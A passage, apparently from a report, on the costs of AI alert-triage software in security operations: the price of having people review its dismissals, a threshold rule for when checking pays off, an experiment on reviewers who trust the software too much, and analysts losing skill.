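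The time per correction rises as software improves, because reviewers have to read more correct verdicts to find each mistake. Suppose people checked the 816 alerts that AIDA would dismiss in the 1,000-alert example and caught 54% of its misses, the same share that analysts caught in the phishing trial. They would spend about nine hours reviewing alerts for each attack they found. At $60 an hour, that is $540 per attack, which could still be worth paying if the attack was serious.

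Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a rule for deciding when checking is no longer worthwhile. Suppose finding an error takes $\kappa$ minutes on average when there is one to find, correcting it takes $R$ minutes, and letting it through costs $c$ minutes of later work. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

In Lijo's example, $\kappa$ is 5 minutes, $R$ is 10 and $c$ is 600, which gives a threshold of 0.85%. About 0.7% of AIDA's dismissals were wrong, so checking them would not quite be worthwhile with these values. If $c$ were 100 hours instead of ten, the threshold would fall to 0.08%, and checking them would be worthwhile. A team has to estimate its own error rate from audits before it can use the rule.

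Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer trusts the software too much, using an AI reviewer that checked figures in short financial briefs. When told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but it does show why a team shouldn't count faster review as time saved until it has checked for errors that got through.

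### Loss of skill

Sudhakaran and Kshetri point out that forensic practitioners must stay proficient in traditional methods while learning to use AI tools. They treat this as a training burden but don't measure it. No study seems to have measured skill loss among security analysts or forensic examiners who use AI. The nearest evidence is the clinical study of doctors who had used AI for several months. When they worked without it, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

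If analysts' catch rate fell in the same proportion, someone who used to catch 90% of real alerts without help would catch only about 71%. The SOC might not notice the loss until the software failed or an analyst needed to recognise that one of its verdicts was wrong.

Regular practice would cost relatively little. If analysts judged 50 of the 1,000 daily alerts before seeing AIDA's verdict, the work would take about 100 minutes and cost $100, or 7% of the $1,523 that AIDA saved. At a 1% attack rate, though, those 50 alerts would include a real attack only every other day on average, so the team would also need to practise on recorded attacks with known answers.
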